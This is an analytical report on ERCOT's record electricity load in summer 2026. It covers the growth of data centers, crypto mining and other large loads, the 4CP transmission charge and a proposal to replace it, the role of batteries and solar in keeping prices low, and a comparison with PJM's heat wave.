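Data centers are one of several sources of growth. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that ERCOT expected demand to nearly double by 2030, and listed the main reasons as population growth, more extreme weather, cryptocurrency mines, data centers and the electrification of oil and gas production.

Population growth is the steadiest of these. *Evaluating the Impact of Population Growth and Applying Decarbonization Regulations* (2025) reports that Texas's power use grew 1.7% a year from 2001 to 2022, while its population grew 1.6% a year. At 1.7% a year, the record weekly average of 70.0 GW in 2023 would have risen to 73.6 GW by 2026 in equally hot weather. That would account for 3.6 GW of the 4.5 GW increase to 74.5 GW, without any boom in data centers. The rate is only a rough guide to the effect of population, because it also reflects industrial growth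 and savings from more efficient appliances.

Growth has been faster lately. According to ERCOT, energy use on its grid rose by 3.1% a year from 2014 to 2024. Between the first nine months of 2021 and the same period of 2025, BIC Magazine reported a 23% increase, or 5.3% a year, which is about three times the long-run rate. Population growth can explain perhaps a third of that. Even so, demand rose by 5.4% in the first nine months of 2026, far less than the 14% EIA had forecast in October 2025.

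Oil and gas producers add load when they replace gas or diesel engines with electric motors, which run day and night. Michael Pickens, an analyst at S&P Global, said in July that western Texas had the strongest growth on the grid and attributed it to new data centers and the oil and gas sector. He did not say how much of the growth came from each.

ERCOT did not have a full breakdown either. Woodfin (2026), in *2026 Summer Weather and Operations Outlook*, told the board that ERCOT had asked utilities in the Far West about every load that had connected in the last 12 months, was still increasing its use, or planned to connect within 30 months. The request, sent on April 27, covered the type of customer and its highest daytime and nighttime use in each quarter. Replies were due on June 26, less than a month before the record peak. Demand was also growing outside the oilfields. Woodfin said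 ERCOT might need 26 new plans for managing overloaded lines, 42% more than it had, because of rising demand in the Far West, West, North Central and South Central regions.

Factories are harder to measure. ERCOT's base forecast predicts the number of industrial premises from housing, population and employment, but that number does not measure how much power a new plant draws.

Two smaller changes, growth in electric vehicle charging and in rooftop solar, roughly cancel out. ERCOT's 2025 forecast projected that peak electric vehicle charging would rise from 474 MW in 2025 to 636 MW in 2026, while rooftop solar's reduction of the summer peak would grow from 737 to 1,000 MW. Hanson and colleagues reported in July that ERCOT had since lowered its rooftop solar forecast.

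### Testing the two simple explanations

Heat was not the only cause of the higher load in 2026. August 2026 was cooler than August 2023 in three of the four large cities, yet generation was about 7% higher, even after allowing for battery charging.

Hotter weather does not explain the growth in July either. *Summer 2023* (Parsons, 2023) reports that Austin had 45 consecutive days of 100°F or more ending on August 21, 2023, so the run must have begun on July 8. In July 2026 Austin was cooler than normal, but generation across the grid was 8.7% higher than the preliminary total for July 2023.

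Weather, rather than data centers, must account for most of the rise in ERCOT's load after June 2026. The June peak was 82.8 GW, below the 2023 record, and load then rose by more than 8 GW before July 22. Data centers run all year, and ERCOT expected only about 1.7 GW of new large loads from May to September.

Metered demand also suggests that growth in large loads explains only a small part of the increase. The large loads that ERCOT tracks after approving them to energize drew a combined 3,820 MW in July 2025 (ERCOT, 2025) and 4,370 MW in July 2026, a rise of about 0.55 GW. The highest weekly average load rose by about 6.8 GW from one summer to the next. The tracked group leaves out some older data centers, but their growth cannot account for the difference. ERCOT's *System Operations Update* (2026) reported that data centers' actual demand grew 15.5% between January 2025 and January 2026.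 To add 6.8 GW at that rate, data centers would already have had to be drawing 44 GW, more than half of all load in Texas.

By rough estimates, underlying growth supplied about a quarter to a half of the 6.8 GW increase over 2025, and hotter weather supplied the rest. The lower estimate assumes that the record weeks of 2023 and 2026 were equally hot, which puts underlying growth at 4.5 GW over three years, or 1.5 GW a year. That is probably too low, because August 2023 was hotter in most large cities and growth may have sped up. The higher estimate applies the 5.4% growth in demand over the first nine months of 2026 to the 2025 load, which gives 3.7 GW, though heat caused some of that 5.4%.

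Judging by monthly temperatures, the record week of 2026 was probably no hotter than that of 2023. If so, underlying growth accounts for the entire 4.5 GW increase in load between them, and growth was even larger if the 2026 week was cooler.

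## Estimating what data centers and other large users added

Data centers and other large users account for part of the underlying growth since 2023. They can't have added more to the record than their metered demand. Requests to connect, which total several times the state's present load, can't be used to estimate how much these users added.

### Approved load and observed load

ERCOT tracks each large load from its first request until it is running. The size threshold is 75 MW behind a single connection, or 20 MW for a site next to a power plant, according to *ERCOT Experience with Flexibility in Large Loads*, a presentation by Agee Springer, who manages large-load connections at ERCOT. A tracked site needs ERCOT's approval to energize before it can draw power.

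By July 2026, sites totaling 9,456 MW had this approval, but ERCOT had observed only 4,370 MW of use, or 46%. One reason is that approval covers a site's full planned size, while a data center may take years to fill with computers.

The table shows how the two totals changed over a year. The October figures come from ERCOT (2025) and the March ones from ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026), which misprints the year as 2025.

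| Month | Approved to energize | Observed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 7,502 MW | 3,694 MW | 49% |
| October 2025 | 7,502 MW | 4,126 MW | 55% |
| March 2026 | 9,042 MW | 3,883 MW | 43% |
| June 2026 | 8,926 MW | 3,966 MW | 44% |
| July 2026 | 9,456 MW | 4,370 MW | 46% |

From October to July, approved load rose by 1,954 MW and observed load by only 244 MW. Using new approvals to estimate new demand would have overestimated it eightfold. Small monthly changes in the observed total mean little. ERCOT called the August 2025 figure a slight increase over July, but the July figure it had given earlier, 3,820 MW, was higher than the August one.

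### Why the site peaks overstate demand

The 4,370 MW is the sum of each site's highest draw in July, and those highs can fall on different days. Suppose a cryptocurrency mine draws 100 MW on a cool night and 20 MW on a hot afternoon, while a data center draws 90 MW that night and 100 MW that afternoon. Their site peaks add up to 200 MW, but their combined draw peaks at 190 MW on the cool night and is 120 MW on the hot afternoon, when the grid is under the most strain.

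According to ERCOT, the sites' individual peaks in March 2026 added up to 3,883 MW, and the most they drew together at any moment was 3,801 MW, about 2% less. If the same ratio held in July, their highest simultaneous draw that month was about 4,280 MW. That peak could have come at any hour, including 3 a.m.

The April bulletin from ERCOT (2026) gives a much higher figure of 5.9 GW for "Observed Energized" large loads, and lists another 3.2 GW as approved but not operational. Together they total 9.1 GW, close to the approved total for March, so the bulletin covers essentially the same sites. Its figure is higher because "Observed Energized" adds up the highest draw each site has ever had. A mine that once drew 300 MW and now draws 150 MW counts as 300 MW in this all-time total and 150 MW in the monthly one.

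About 2 GW of load had therefore run at some point but not in March. ERCOT describes both totals as operational load, so they are easy to confuse. The monthly total is the right one for the summer record, because power drawn in an earlier year adds nothing to load in July 2026.

### What was already there in 2023

Many of these sites were running when ERCOT set its previous records. *Large Load Interconnection Status* (Springer, 2023) reported all-time site peaks totaling 2,347 MW and a highest simultaneous draw of 1,967 MW. ERCOT later found that it had misclassified some projects. *Large Load Interconnection Status & Analytics Update* (Neel, 2024) gives a corrected total of 2,379 MW for the September 2023 site peaks and the same simultaneous figure. ERCOT corrected approved load by much more, from 3,055 to 3,926 MW.

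Growth since then depends on the measure, and the measure has to be the same at both ends.

| Measure | September 2023 | 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all-time site peaks | 2.4 GW | 5.9 GW (April) | 3.5 GW |
| Highest simultaneous draw | 2.0 GW | 4.3 GW (July, estimated) | 2.3 GW |

The 3.5 GW estimate is probably too high, because an all-time peak doesn't fall when a site's demand does. The 2.3 GW estimate is closer to what the grid had to serve, though the comparison is imperfect because the 2023 figure is the highest draw up to that date and the 2026 figure covers one month. Subtracting 2,347 MW from 4,370 MW would be a mistake, since the first number is an all-time total and the second is a monthly one.

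Measured consistently by all-time site peaks, the share of approved load in use rose from 61% in September 2023 to 65% in April 2026. The apparent fall from 77% in Springer's original report to 46% in July 2026 comes from the correction and the change of measure.

### The bound on the record

The weekly average record rose by 4.5 GW between 2023 and 2026, and the hourly peak rose by 5.6 GW. The tracked sites could have added at most about 4.4 GW by July 2026, even if they had drawn nothing in August 2023. Other customers therefore accounted for at least 1.2 GW of the rise in the peak.

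The ceiling is less decisive for the weekly average because, at 4.4 GW, it is almost as large as the full 4.5 GW rise. It is also a July figure, and the record week came in August. Observed load grew by 404 MW between June and July, and another increase of that size would lift the ceiling to 4.8 GW, above the full rise.

But the assumption behind the ceiling is false, because the tracked sites had already drawn up to 2 GW together by September 2023. With 2.3 GW of growth, they would account for about half of the rise in the weekly average, assuming they ran about as steadily in both record weeks. If mines were idle for much of the 2023 week, the sites added more.

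Large users therefore account for a much larger share of the increase since 2023 than of the increase since 2025. Most of the tracked group's growth came before July 2025, and the 0.55 GW it added over the next year equals only 8% of that year's rise in the highest weekly average load.

If large users added 2.3 GW and the weather was the same in both weeks, other customers added roughly 2.2 GW. That is less than the 3.6 GW expected from long-run growth, but the long-run rate already includes some large industrial users, and the 2026 week may well have been cooler.

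### Mines and data centers outside the count

The tracked group leaves out sites below the size threshold and many that connected before ERCOT's tracking began in 2022. The omitted load is substantial. ERCOT estimated that cryptocurrency miners cut their use by about 4,100 MW during a winter storm in January 2026. That is more than the entire tracked group, including its data centers, drew in March, so some of the miners must have been outside it.

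Data centers cut their use by only about 170 MW in response to the same storm. Cryptocurrency miners can stop whenever power costs more than the coins are worth, but most data centers have customers waiting for results.

The 15.5% growth in data centers' actual demand between January 2025 and January 2026 comes from a separate, broader ERCOT survey. It covers about 400 sites of 1 MW or more and excludes mining. The accompanying chart of average daily demand runs from 3,000 to 3,700 MW. If demand was within that range in both months, it started between 3,000 and 3,200 MW and grew by 465 to 500 MW. The same sites had 9,850 MW of installed capacity, so they used less than 40% of it.

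Woodfin told the board in June 2026 that mining load had grown by 466 MW since September 2025, or about 0.6 GW a year. Data centers add about 0.5 GW a year. If both had grown at these rates since the summer of 2023, they would have added about 3.3 GW, or nearly three-quarters of the rise in the weekly record. Constant growth is a strong assumption, because one year's growth is weak evidence of growth in the two years before it. Still, this estimate includes small and old sites, and it falls between the 2.3 and 3.5 GW from the tracked group. Adding it to those figures would count many sites twice.

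Woodfin expected large loads to grow by 1,725 MW between May and September 2026, but little of that growth had arrived by the July peak. Observed load in June was slightly below May's, so the rise from May to July was less than 404 MW. Unless the projects were late, the other 1.3 GW would have had to come in August and September.

Not all of this growth came from artificial intelligence. In March 2025, tracked sites with about 6,300 MW had approval to energize, and most of that capacity was cryptocurrency mining and traditional data centers, according to ESIG (2025), an association of grid engineers. Some of the new large loads of 2026 are industrial plants. FactSet lists an expansion of the Corpus Christi plant that liquefies natural gas for export, and a larger steel mill at Sinton.

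### A worked case: Stargate at Abilene

According to FactSet, the largest new load in Texas in 2026 was the Stargate data center campus in Abilene, which serves the AI company OpenAI. FactSet estimated the campus's load growth from load distribution factors, the data ERCOT publishes on how load divides among substations. The highest hourly loads at two substations next to the campus rose by a combined total of about 400 MW from 2025 to 2026, or about a third of the campus's planned 1.2 GW.

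The 400 MW is an increase, and the campus may already have drawn some power in 2025. The substations may also serve other customers, and their two highest hours need not coincide. With those reservations, it is possible to work out what the campus can have done to the record:

- If it drew the extra 400 MW in every hour of the record week, it added 0.4 GW to the weekly average of 74.5 GW, or about 0.5%.
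- That is 9% of the rise since 2023 and 6% of the rise since 2025.
- It is also nearly three-quarters of the 0.55 GW by which the whole tracked group grew from July 2025 to July 2026.
- At its full 1.2 GW, the campus would add another 0.8 GW.

Butler (2026), in *ERCOT Operations*, equates 1 MW with the use of about 250 residential customers in peak hours. At that rate, the 400 MW would serve about 100,000 homes.

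The effect is far more visible locally. Grid Status attributed a steep rise in load in ERCOT's small West weather region to the campus. In a region with 2 GW of load, for example, 400 MW would be a 20% increase. A chart of the West region is good evidence that data centers have arrived in Abilene, but extrapolating from it would greatly overstate their share of growth across Texas.

ERCOT also has a West *load zone*, a larger pricing area that includes the Permian Basin. It accounted for 2,837 of the 4,479 MW approved to energize in May 2024, according to Neel. About half of those 2,837 MW were in use, compared with 87% in the other zones.

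### How the 4CP charge works

The transmission charge that large users try to lower pays for high-voltage lines. It depends on the 4CP intervals, when system load is highest in each month from June to September. The current formula appears, alongside a possible replacement, in the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Proposal for Publication of Amendments* (2026). It works in this order:

1. The commission approves the yearly cost of each transmission owner's lines. Dividing that cost by average system load in the four intervals gives a rate per megawatt.
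2. ERCOT measures how much each local utility's customers drew in the same four intervals, and averages the four values. It leaves out battery charging.
3. In the following year, the local utility pays the rate multiplied by its average.
4. The utility recovers the money from its customers, and the largest ones pay according to their own draw in the four intervals.

Suppose the lines cost $5.6 billion a year and the four peaks average 80 GW. (Both numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) The rate is then $70,000 per megawatt. A mine that draws 100 MW around the clock pays $7 million the next year. If it drops to 10 MW in all four peak intervals, it pays $700,000 and saves $6.3 million. If it drops in only three of them, its average is (10 + 10 + 10 + 100) ÷ 4 = 32.5 MW, and it pays about $2.3 million.

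Nobody knows the peak interval until the month is over, so the mine has to cut on every likely afternoon. If it cuts for four hours on five afternoons a month, it gives up 90 MW × 80 hours = 7,200 MWh of use over four months. The saving is worth $875 for each of those megawatt-hours, so shutting down for those hours makes financial sense only for a business that earns less than that from its electricity. This may partly explain why miners cut so much more than data centers do.

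The cost of the lines stays the same, so other customers pay the difference. If large users cut 4.3 GW in the example, the average without their cuts would have been 84.3 GW and the rate about $66,400. The cuts raise the rate to $70,000, so every customer that did not cut its use pays 5.4% more.

These cuts are voluntary. They are separate from ERCOT's paid programs, in which customers agree in advance to reduce load when instructed, and from the compulsory cuts under Senate Bill 6. One of the paid programs, Emergency Response Service, starts when fast-responding reserves fall below 3,000 MW, according to Butler. A 4CP cut can happen on an afternoon with ample supply, just because load is high.

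### Why large users show up more in averages

A mine that cuts its load from 100 MW to 10 MW for four hours on each of five afternoons adds 89 MW to the weekly average, but only 10 MW to the system peak if the peak falls in one of those hours. A data center that draws a constant 100 MW adds 100 MW to both.

Across the whole grid, too, cutting load at peak hours lowers the weekly average much less than the peak. Woodfin put the 4CP response in 2025 at about 4.3 GW. A cut of that size at the peak hour lowers the peak by the same amount. If the cut lasts four hours on one afternoon, it lowers the weekly average by 0.1 GW (4.3 × 4 ÷ 168). Repeating it on five afternoons lowers the average by 0.5 GW.

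This makes it hard to estimate how much large users added to the *peak*. The tracked sites could have been drawing anywhere from almost nothing to 2 GW on August 10, 2023, and from almost nothing to 4.4 GW on July 22, 2026. They could therefore have added up to 4.4 GW to the 5.6 GW rise, or reduced it if they ran in 2023 and shut down in 2026. The weekly average allows a much narrower estimate because a few hours of cuts hardly change it.

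Forecasts have the same difficulty. ERCOT's standard load forecast does not explicitly model how miners respond to prices, although it reflects some of their past behavior. Since June 2025, operators have also used a separate mining forecast that includes responses to prices and to 4CP. Woodfin wrote that ERCOT would add the 4,300 MW back to its base forecast for the summer peak. If the published forecast of 92.2 GW included that amount, it was an estimate of what the peak would be without any voluntary cuts.

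### July 22 and the weeks after

Load set a record on Tuesday, July 21, and a large user could reasonably have guessed that this was the July peak. But on Wednesday, load passed Tuesday's peak soon after noon and kept rising, well above the forecast. In the example, a mine that cut its power use on Tuesday and ran at full power on Wednesday would owe $1.75 million for July alone.

Grid Status concluded that demand that Wednesday was high enough to outweigh any early-afternoon cuts. It did not estimate the size of those cuts, so it is impossible to say whether the peak would have been 92 or 95 GW if no one had cut. Low prices had removed the other reason to cut.

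After the record, another hour above 91 GW in July was unlikely, so large users could run through hot afternoons with little risk to their transmission bills. Grid Status noted that load forecasts moved closer to the record the following week, and named this reduced risk as one possible cause, along with continued heat. Some of the high load at the end of July may therefore have come from existing customers that stopped cutting their use.

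In August, large users had a new monthly coincident peak to predict, which was harder because load was high on almost every afternoon. On August 18, ERCOT forecast new records from August 20 to 24, which gave large users a reason to cut their load on the last three days of the record week. If they cut 4.3 GW for four hours on each of those days, the weekly average would have been 74.8 GW without the cuts, instead of 74.5 GW, and the afternoon peaks would have been up to 4.3 GW higher. Such cuts could help explain why a week with record average load had no record hour, but no one has published a measurement of them.

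### A proposal to replace 4CP

The charge may soon change. Senate Bill 6 requires the commission to review how it assigns transmission costs and to amend its rules by December 31, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Request for Comments on Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery*. In July 2026 the commission proposed replacing the four summer peaks with twelve, one for each month from October to September, each measured over 30 minutes. It accepted comments until August 11.

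A mine would then have to respond all year. The average of twelve monthly peaks is lower than the average of four summer ones, so the rate per megawatt would be higher. If the average in the example fell from 80 to 70 GW, the rate would rise from $70,000 to $80,000.

| What the 100 MW mine does | Bill under 4CP | Bill under 12CP |
|---|---|---|
| Never cuts | $7.0 million | $8.0 million |
| Cuts to 10 MW at the four summer peaks | $0.7 million | $5.6 million |
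| Cuts to 10 MW at all twelve peaks | $0.7 million | $0.8 million |

If charges depended only on the twelve peaks, a mine could still save money by cutting its use at all of them. The proposal therefore adds a minimum billing demand for large loads, fixed for 20 years. If the minimum were 80 MW, for example, the mine would pay at least $6.4 million and would lose most of its reason to cut at the peaks. The commission asked whether the minimum should decline over time and whether data centers and mines should have their own rates.

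Under the proposal, billing would begin as soon as the grid could serve a large customer, even if the customer was not yet drawing power, so customers would pay for capacity they had reserved but were not using. New large customers would also pay for their own connections. Whether they must pay directly for the wider grid work they cause was still undecided in August, according to Masum (2026), in *Who Pays for the High-Powered Grid that Data Centers Need?*.

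A change in the charge would also complicate later comparisons with the 2026 record. If large users stopped cutting their use at summer peaks, the hourly peak could rise by as much as 4.3 GW without any new customers. The weekly average would rise by at most about 0.5 GW if they had been cutting for four hours on five afternoons a week.

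## Judging whether supply kept up

Supply kept up with the record load in the summer of 2026, but on a few late evenings there was less to spare than the afternoon figures suggest. Emergency notices, spare reserves, net load, prices and equipment behavior all support that judgment. No single check is enough, because a grid can have ample power at 6 p.m. and run short at 9 p.m., or have ample power all day and still fail if several large sites disconnect at the same moment.

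### Emergency notices and spare reserves

When power runs short, ERCOT can ask customers to use less through a conservation appeal. If reserves keep falling, it declares an energy emergency, which has three levels. At the third level, utilities cut off groups of customers in turn.

ERCOT came close to that in 2023. It issued six appeals between August 24 and 30 alone, according to Heatmap's *The Texas Grid Has Had a Boring Summer Thanks to Batteries* (2026). It soon declared a Level 2 emergency. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Walks 'Balancing Act' During Recent EEA* lists unusual heat, low wind and the evening drop in solar output among the causes.

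Heatmap found no appeals in 2026 up to August 26. ERCOT issued two notices in July, one for a geomagnetic storm and one because a scheduling program did not finish on time. It issued nine in June, all because it posted its day-ahead market results late. The content of the notices matters more than their number, since June had more notices than July but a peak load 8 GW lower.

At the July 22 peak, ERCOT's plants and batteries could have supplied over 20 GW more than they were supplying, according to Rosenthal and Hast. This reserve was over a fifth of the load, but the figure is for 6 p.m., when the sun was still well up.

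ERCOT can also order a plant to run when its owner had not planned to, and frequent orders suggest that operators expect to run short. In July, such orders covered 22 generating units for a total of 422 hours, 89% of them to secure enough capacity. That is equivalent to one unit running for a little more than half the month. Reserves were cheap, with ERCOT's day-ahead purchases costing $9.85 million in July, or about 19 cents per megawatt-hour generated.

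### July 22, hour by hour

Net load is load minus wind and solar output. Other plants and batteries must supply it, so it measures the strain on them better than total load does. The table covers the record day, using figures from Grid Status, from Mey, and from Wamsted and Feaster's *Despite record summer demand, solar, storage kept ERCOT prices low*.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Just after noon | Load passed the previous day's record of 87.5 GW. |
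| 6 p.m. | Load peaked at 91.1 GW. Gas supplied 48% and solar about 32% (28.7 GW). |
| About 8 p.m. | Net load peaked at 75,733 MW. Gas supplied about 55% of the power, and batteries were second at 11.4 GW. |
| 9 p.m. | Batteries still met 11.9% of demand. |
| About 10 p.m. | Battery output fell, and the real-time price began to climb. It reached $378 per MWh late in the evening. |

Demand is hardest to meet after load peaks because solar output falls much faster than load. At 8 p.m., air conditioners are still cooling hot buildings, but the sun is close to setting. At 6 p.m., load minus solar was 62.4 GW, and net load, which also subtracts wind, would be lower still. Net load therefore rose by at least 13 GW between 6 and 8 p.m., while load was falling.

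Batteries probably covered more than half of that rise. The battery fleet as a whole was charging when load peaked. Two hours later it was supplying 11.4 GW, about 15% of net load, which left 64.3 GW for gas, coal, nuclear and other plants. Battery output peaked that day at 11.98 GW, a record at the time.

The old record for net load dated from a winter morning, February 20, 2025, when it reached 68,398 MW. The new record was 10.7% higher, while the load record rose 6.5%. Additional solar panels reduce net load in the afternoon but barely reduce it after sunset. As more of them connect, the grid's hardest summer hour moves into the evening, and the daily load peak becomes a poorer guide to whether supply is adequate.

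### Prices in 2023 and 2026

ERCOT runs two energy markets. In the day-ahead market, companies buy and sell power for each hour of the next day. The real-time market covers what they did not arrange in advance, and its prices change every five minutes.

Prices in both markets were far lower in 2026 than in 2023. All the figures in the table come from Wamsted and Feaster.

| Measure | 2023 | 2026 |
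|---|---|---|
| Days from June to September with a day-ahead price above $125 per MWh | 75 | 5 |
| Highest day-ahead price | $4,213 | $229 |
| High real-time price on the day of the record peak | $4,477 | $378 |
| Installed solar | 22,153 MW | 41,185 MW |
| Installed batteries | 5,090 MW | 21,564 MW |
| Solar's share of the average daily peak in August | 13.6% | almost 33% |

(Utility Dive gives a solar capacity of 53.5 GW, from the industry's trade association. That figure is for all of Texas, and it probably includes rooftop panels.)

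Solar supplied about 11 GW of the average August peak in 2023 and about 29 GW in 2026. The peak rose by only 5 GW, so all other sources together supplied almost 13 GW less at the peak than in 2023. EIA's *ERCOT increasingly meets rising demand with solar, wind, and batteries* (2025) had already reported that midday solar output in summer had doubled from 12 to 24 GW since 2023, while gas's share at midday had fallen from 50% to 37%.

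High load no longer means high prices. When load passed 90 GW at about 4 p.m. on August 24, 2026, the real-time price was about $46, according to Heatmap.

### How extra supply lowers the price

ERCOT's dispatch program accepts the cheapest offers first. The last offer accepted sets the price for every seller, though prices differ by location when transmission lines are full. Prices therefore stay moderate until the cheap offers run out, then rise steeply, up to a cap of $5,000 per MWh.

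In an invented example, net load is 75 GW. Plants offer 60 GW at $40 or less, another 8 GW at $100 and a last 4 GW at $500. The total is 72 GW, so the grid is 3 GW short and the price goes to the cap. If batteries also offer 11 GW at $90, the program takes the first 60 GW, the 11 GW from batteries and 4 GW of the $100 offers, and the price is $100. Two hours later the batteries are empty and net load is 70 GW, so the program needs 2 GW of the $500 offers and the price rises to $500.

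On July 22, the price again peaked after battery output fell. A low price is therefore good evidence that the grid had cheap supply left over.

Solar and battery capacity had grown since 2023, but other conditions had changed too. Gas was cheap in the summer of 2026, which lowers the price at which gas plants offer power, and ERCOT had switched to its RTC+B market design in December 2025. Cheap gas can explain a price of $30 instead of $45, but it can't explain the absence of prices above $1,000, because prices rise that high when supply is nearly exhausted.

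The trend also began before the new design. Woodfin and Collins wrote that costs were lower in summer 2025 than in 2023 because of batteries and milder weather. Mild weather cannot explain the low prices of 2026, when load set a record. ERCOT's independent market monitor, quoted by Wamsted and Feaster, found 40% fewer price spikes in the summer of 2025 than in 2024 and attributed the drop to additional batteries.

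Many of the sources that credit solar and batteries have an interest in that conclusion, including Wamsted and Feaster's clean-energy institute. Doug Lewin, who works for Google, wrote that solar was the difference between Texas and PJM, the largest eastern grid. Google buys power for data centers and benefits if regulators believe the grid can serve more of them. The supply figures are sound because they come from hourly data that anyone can check.

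Wind and solar supplied roughly all of the increase in demand in the first nine months of 2026, but not more, so Wamsted and Feaster's claim that renewable generation "has outpaced" the market's needs is too strong. Demand grew by 5.4%, and the share of wind and solar rose by 3 percentage points to 40.3%. Wind and solar therefore grew faster than demand in percentage terms. But if demand in 2025 is 100 units, wind and solar rose by 5.2 units, from 37.3 to 42.5, while demand rose by 5.4.

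### The two hardest evenings

ERCOT set its records on July 22, but prices went higher on August 23 and 26. The day-ahead price stayed below $100 on both days, so neither is among the five days when it exceeded $125. *ERCOT*, an analysis by Modo Energy, which sells battery market data, describes what went wrong.

| | July 22 | August 23 | August 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest net load | 75.7 GW | just over 75 GW | 74.6 GW or nearly 76 GW |
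| Battery output peaked | evening | 7:50 p.m. | 8:05 p.m. |
| Price peaked | late evening | 9 p.m. | 10:15 p.m. |
| Highest real-time price | $378 | $561 | $781 |

Modo Energy gives two figures for net load on August 26, 74.6 GW and "nearly 76 GW". It also says that day's net load was the highest of the month, which would rule out 74.6 GW because August 23 was higher. If "nearly 76 GW" is right, August 26 may have broken the July record.

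On August 23, gas, coal and other plants that can run on demand broke down in unusual numbers. When the day-ahead market closed the day before, ERCOT expected 8.0 GW of this capacity to be out of service on the evening of the 23rd. Outages peaked at 11.0 GW, within 0.7 GW of the worst case in ERCOT's planning. Wind was also weak, supplying 8.6 GW at 8 p.m. compared with a day-ahead forecast of 14.8 GW. Batteries supplied a record of about 13.3 GW that evening.

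On August 26, wind averaged only 5.8 GW through the evening, about half its level earlier that week. Batteries had also used much of their energy that morning, when full transmission lines in South Texas raised prices there. They discharged 9.9 GWh before noon, compared with the usual 2.4 GWh. Midday power then cost about $48 per MWh instead of the usual $22, so many battery owners delayed recharging and entered the evening with less stored energy than normal.

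Heatmap's count of conservation appeals doesn't cover the worst of these evenings, August 26, because it was published that afternoon. Modo Energy's account of that night mentions high prices but no emergency. Before the summer, the *Summer Reliability Assessment* (2026) from Texas RE, which monitors grid reliability in the ERCOT region, had rated the risk of an emergency in the early evening as low. That forecast was correct, but on these days the strain came later in the evening.

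### What batteries cannot do

Most batteries on the grid can run at full power for only one to two hours, according to Grid Status. Modo Energy estimates that the fleet held about 25 GWh on a typical day that summer. That much energy would last about two hours at 12 GW, the fleet's highest output on July 22, or about 70 minutes at its full power of 21.6 GW. Batteries can therefore help supply the grid through the hours around sunset, but they can't replace wind power through a whole night of low wind.

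Meeting demand is harder in winter because heating load often peaks before sunrise, when solar panels have produced nothing for 12 hours or more. ERCOT reviewed one such morning, January 28, 2026, after a winter storm. Batteries had discharged from about 88% of their capacity to 21% the evening before. Wind was low and power stayed expensive overnight, so they had recharged to only 44% by 5 a.m. They were down to 10% by 8:10 a.m.

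ERCOT ordered six fuel-burning units to run that morning, with a combined capacity of 1,189 MW, but still fell short of its reserve requirements for part of the period between 6 and 8:35 a.m. At the worst point, it lacked 73% of the slowest type of reserve and 2% of one of the fastest. ERCOT found that nearly empty batteries often can't follow instructions, and concluded that operators should not count on the last 5% of stored energy.

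Battery output peaked at only 4.8 GW that morning, well under half of what the fleet delivered on July 22, because the batteries were short of stored energy. Most articles give installed capacity in megawatts, which would not have shown this shortage.

### Whether low prices discourage new plants

Low prices are good for customers but can weaken the case for building more supply. In ERCOT, plant and battery owners earn most of their money by selling energy and reserves. Other grids, including PJM, also run a capacity market, which pays plants for being available. In Texas, batteries and rarely used gas plants depend on a few expensive hours, and new batteries eliminate those hours.

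The effect was already visible in June 2026, when batteries earned an average of $1.11 per kilowatt of capacity, according to Modo Energy's *ERCOT August 2026 BESS benchmark* (2026). That was the lowest monthly figure on record for ERCOT and 43% less than in June 2025. At that rate, a 100 MW battery would have earned $111,000 for the month.

In August, the average gap between the day's cheapest and most expensive hours in the real-time market more than doubled from July, to $86 per MWh, mostly because of five days of price spikes late in the month. A one-hour battery can earn that gap by buying low and selling high, so August was better for owners. If low revenue slows construction while load keeps growing, spikes will return and make new plants worth building again. But plants take years to build, so a hot week could cause a shortage before they are ready.

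Developers have shown little sign so far of losing interest. At the end of July, ERCOT was tracking requests to connect 166 GW of batteries, 158 GW of solar and 80 GW of gas plants, though many of these projects will never be built. The proposed batteries could store about 398 GWh, enough to run for 2.4 hours at full power. If a fair share of them connected, the battery fleet would be larger and could run longer on a full charge than it can now.

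### PJM in the same summer

PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois. It had its own heat wave in early July and did much worse than ERCOT on most of the same checks.

PJM's load reached 162,713 MW on July 2, according to *June Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026). Adding back the power that some customers were paid not to use gives 168,158 MW, which would beat the 2006 record of 165,563 MW. PJM told S&P Global on July 10 that this was an estimate it still had to verify.

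ERCOT's July notices concerned a solar storm and a slow program. PJM (2026), by contrast, lists six emergency events at the first alert level that month and six orders for customers to reduce load. The federal Department of Energy signed two emergency orders. One waived pollution limits for certain plants, according to FactSet's *Heat Wave Drives Near-Record Load in PJM*. PJM also received approval to curtail data centers and other large loads "as a last resort" (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid*).

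Day-ahead prices in PJM passed $1,000 per MWh on two days. They averaged 90% more from June 25 to July 19 than in the rest of the summer, according to FactSet, while ERCOT's averaged only 15% more during its hot stretch from July 21 to August 23. The periods differ in length, and each percentage depends on how cheap the rest of that grid's summer was, but those differences are too small to explain the gap.

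PJM came close to running out of power on July 2, by a rough calculation. Before the summer, PJM (2026) counted about 180,200 MW of generating capacity. Unplanned outages that day reached 18,100 MW, compared with a seasonal norm of 12,800 MW, according to ReliabilityFirst (2026), which monitors reliability in much of PJM's territory. That left 162,100 MW to serve 168,158 MW of demand, a gap of about 6,000 MW. The paid cuts in demand were about the same size. This calculation leaves out trade with neighboring grids, which ERCOT could not have relied on as much.

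Lewin attributed the difference to solar, an explanation that holds up well for the afternoon. ERCOT had 28.7 GW of solar at its load peak and just over 20 GW in reserve, so losing all its solar then would have left it up to 9 GW short. In PJM, solar and wind together supplied only about 7.5 GW, according to EPRINC's *First Summer 2026 Heat Wave* (2026). EPRINC, an energy research group with roots in the oil industry, stresses that coal and gas plants met the increase in demand.

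But ERCOT also got through 8 p.m., when solar was contributing little directly, without an emergency, relying mostly on batteries and gas plants. PJM also faced demand that was more extreme relative to its plans. Before the paid cuts, its demand was 7.5% above the expected peak of about 156,400 MW. ERCOT's load on July 22 ran above the short-term forecast, as Grid Status noted, but its peak was about 1 GW below the 92.2 GW that ERCOT had forecast for the summer. PJM's difficulties therefore came partly from extreme demand and broken plants, not only from a lack of solar.

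### Do Texas's connection rules explain the difference?

FactSet suggests that ERCOT's "connect and manage" rules may have given it an advantage. These rules let a new power plant connect once the lines near it are ready. If lines farther away fill up, ERCOT orders the plant to produce less. PJM first studies the effect on the wider grid and often requires upgrades there, which can delay a project for years.

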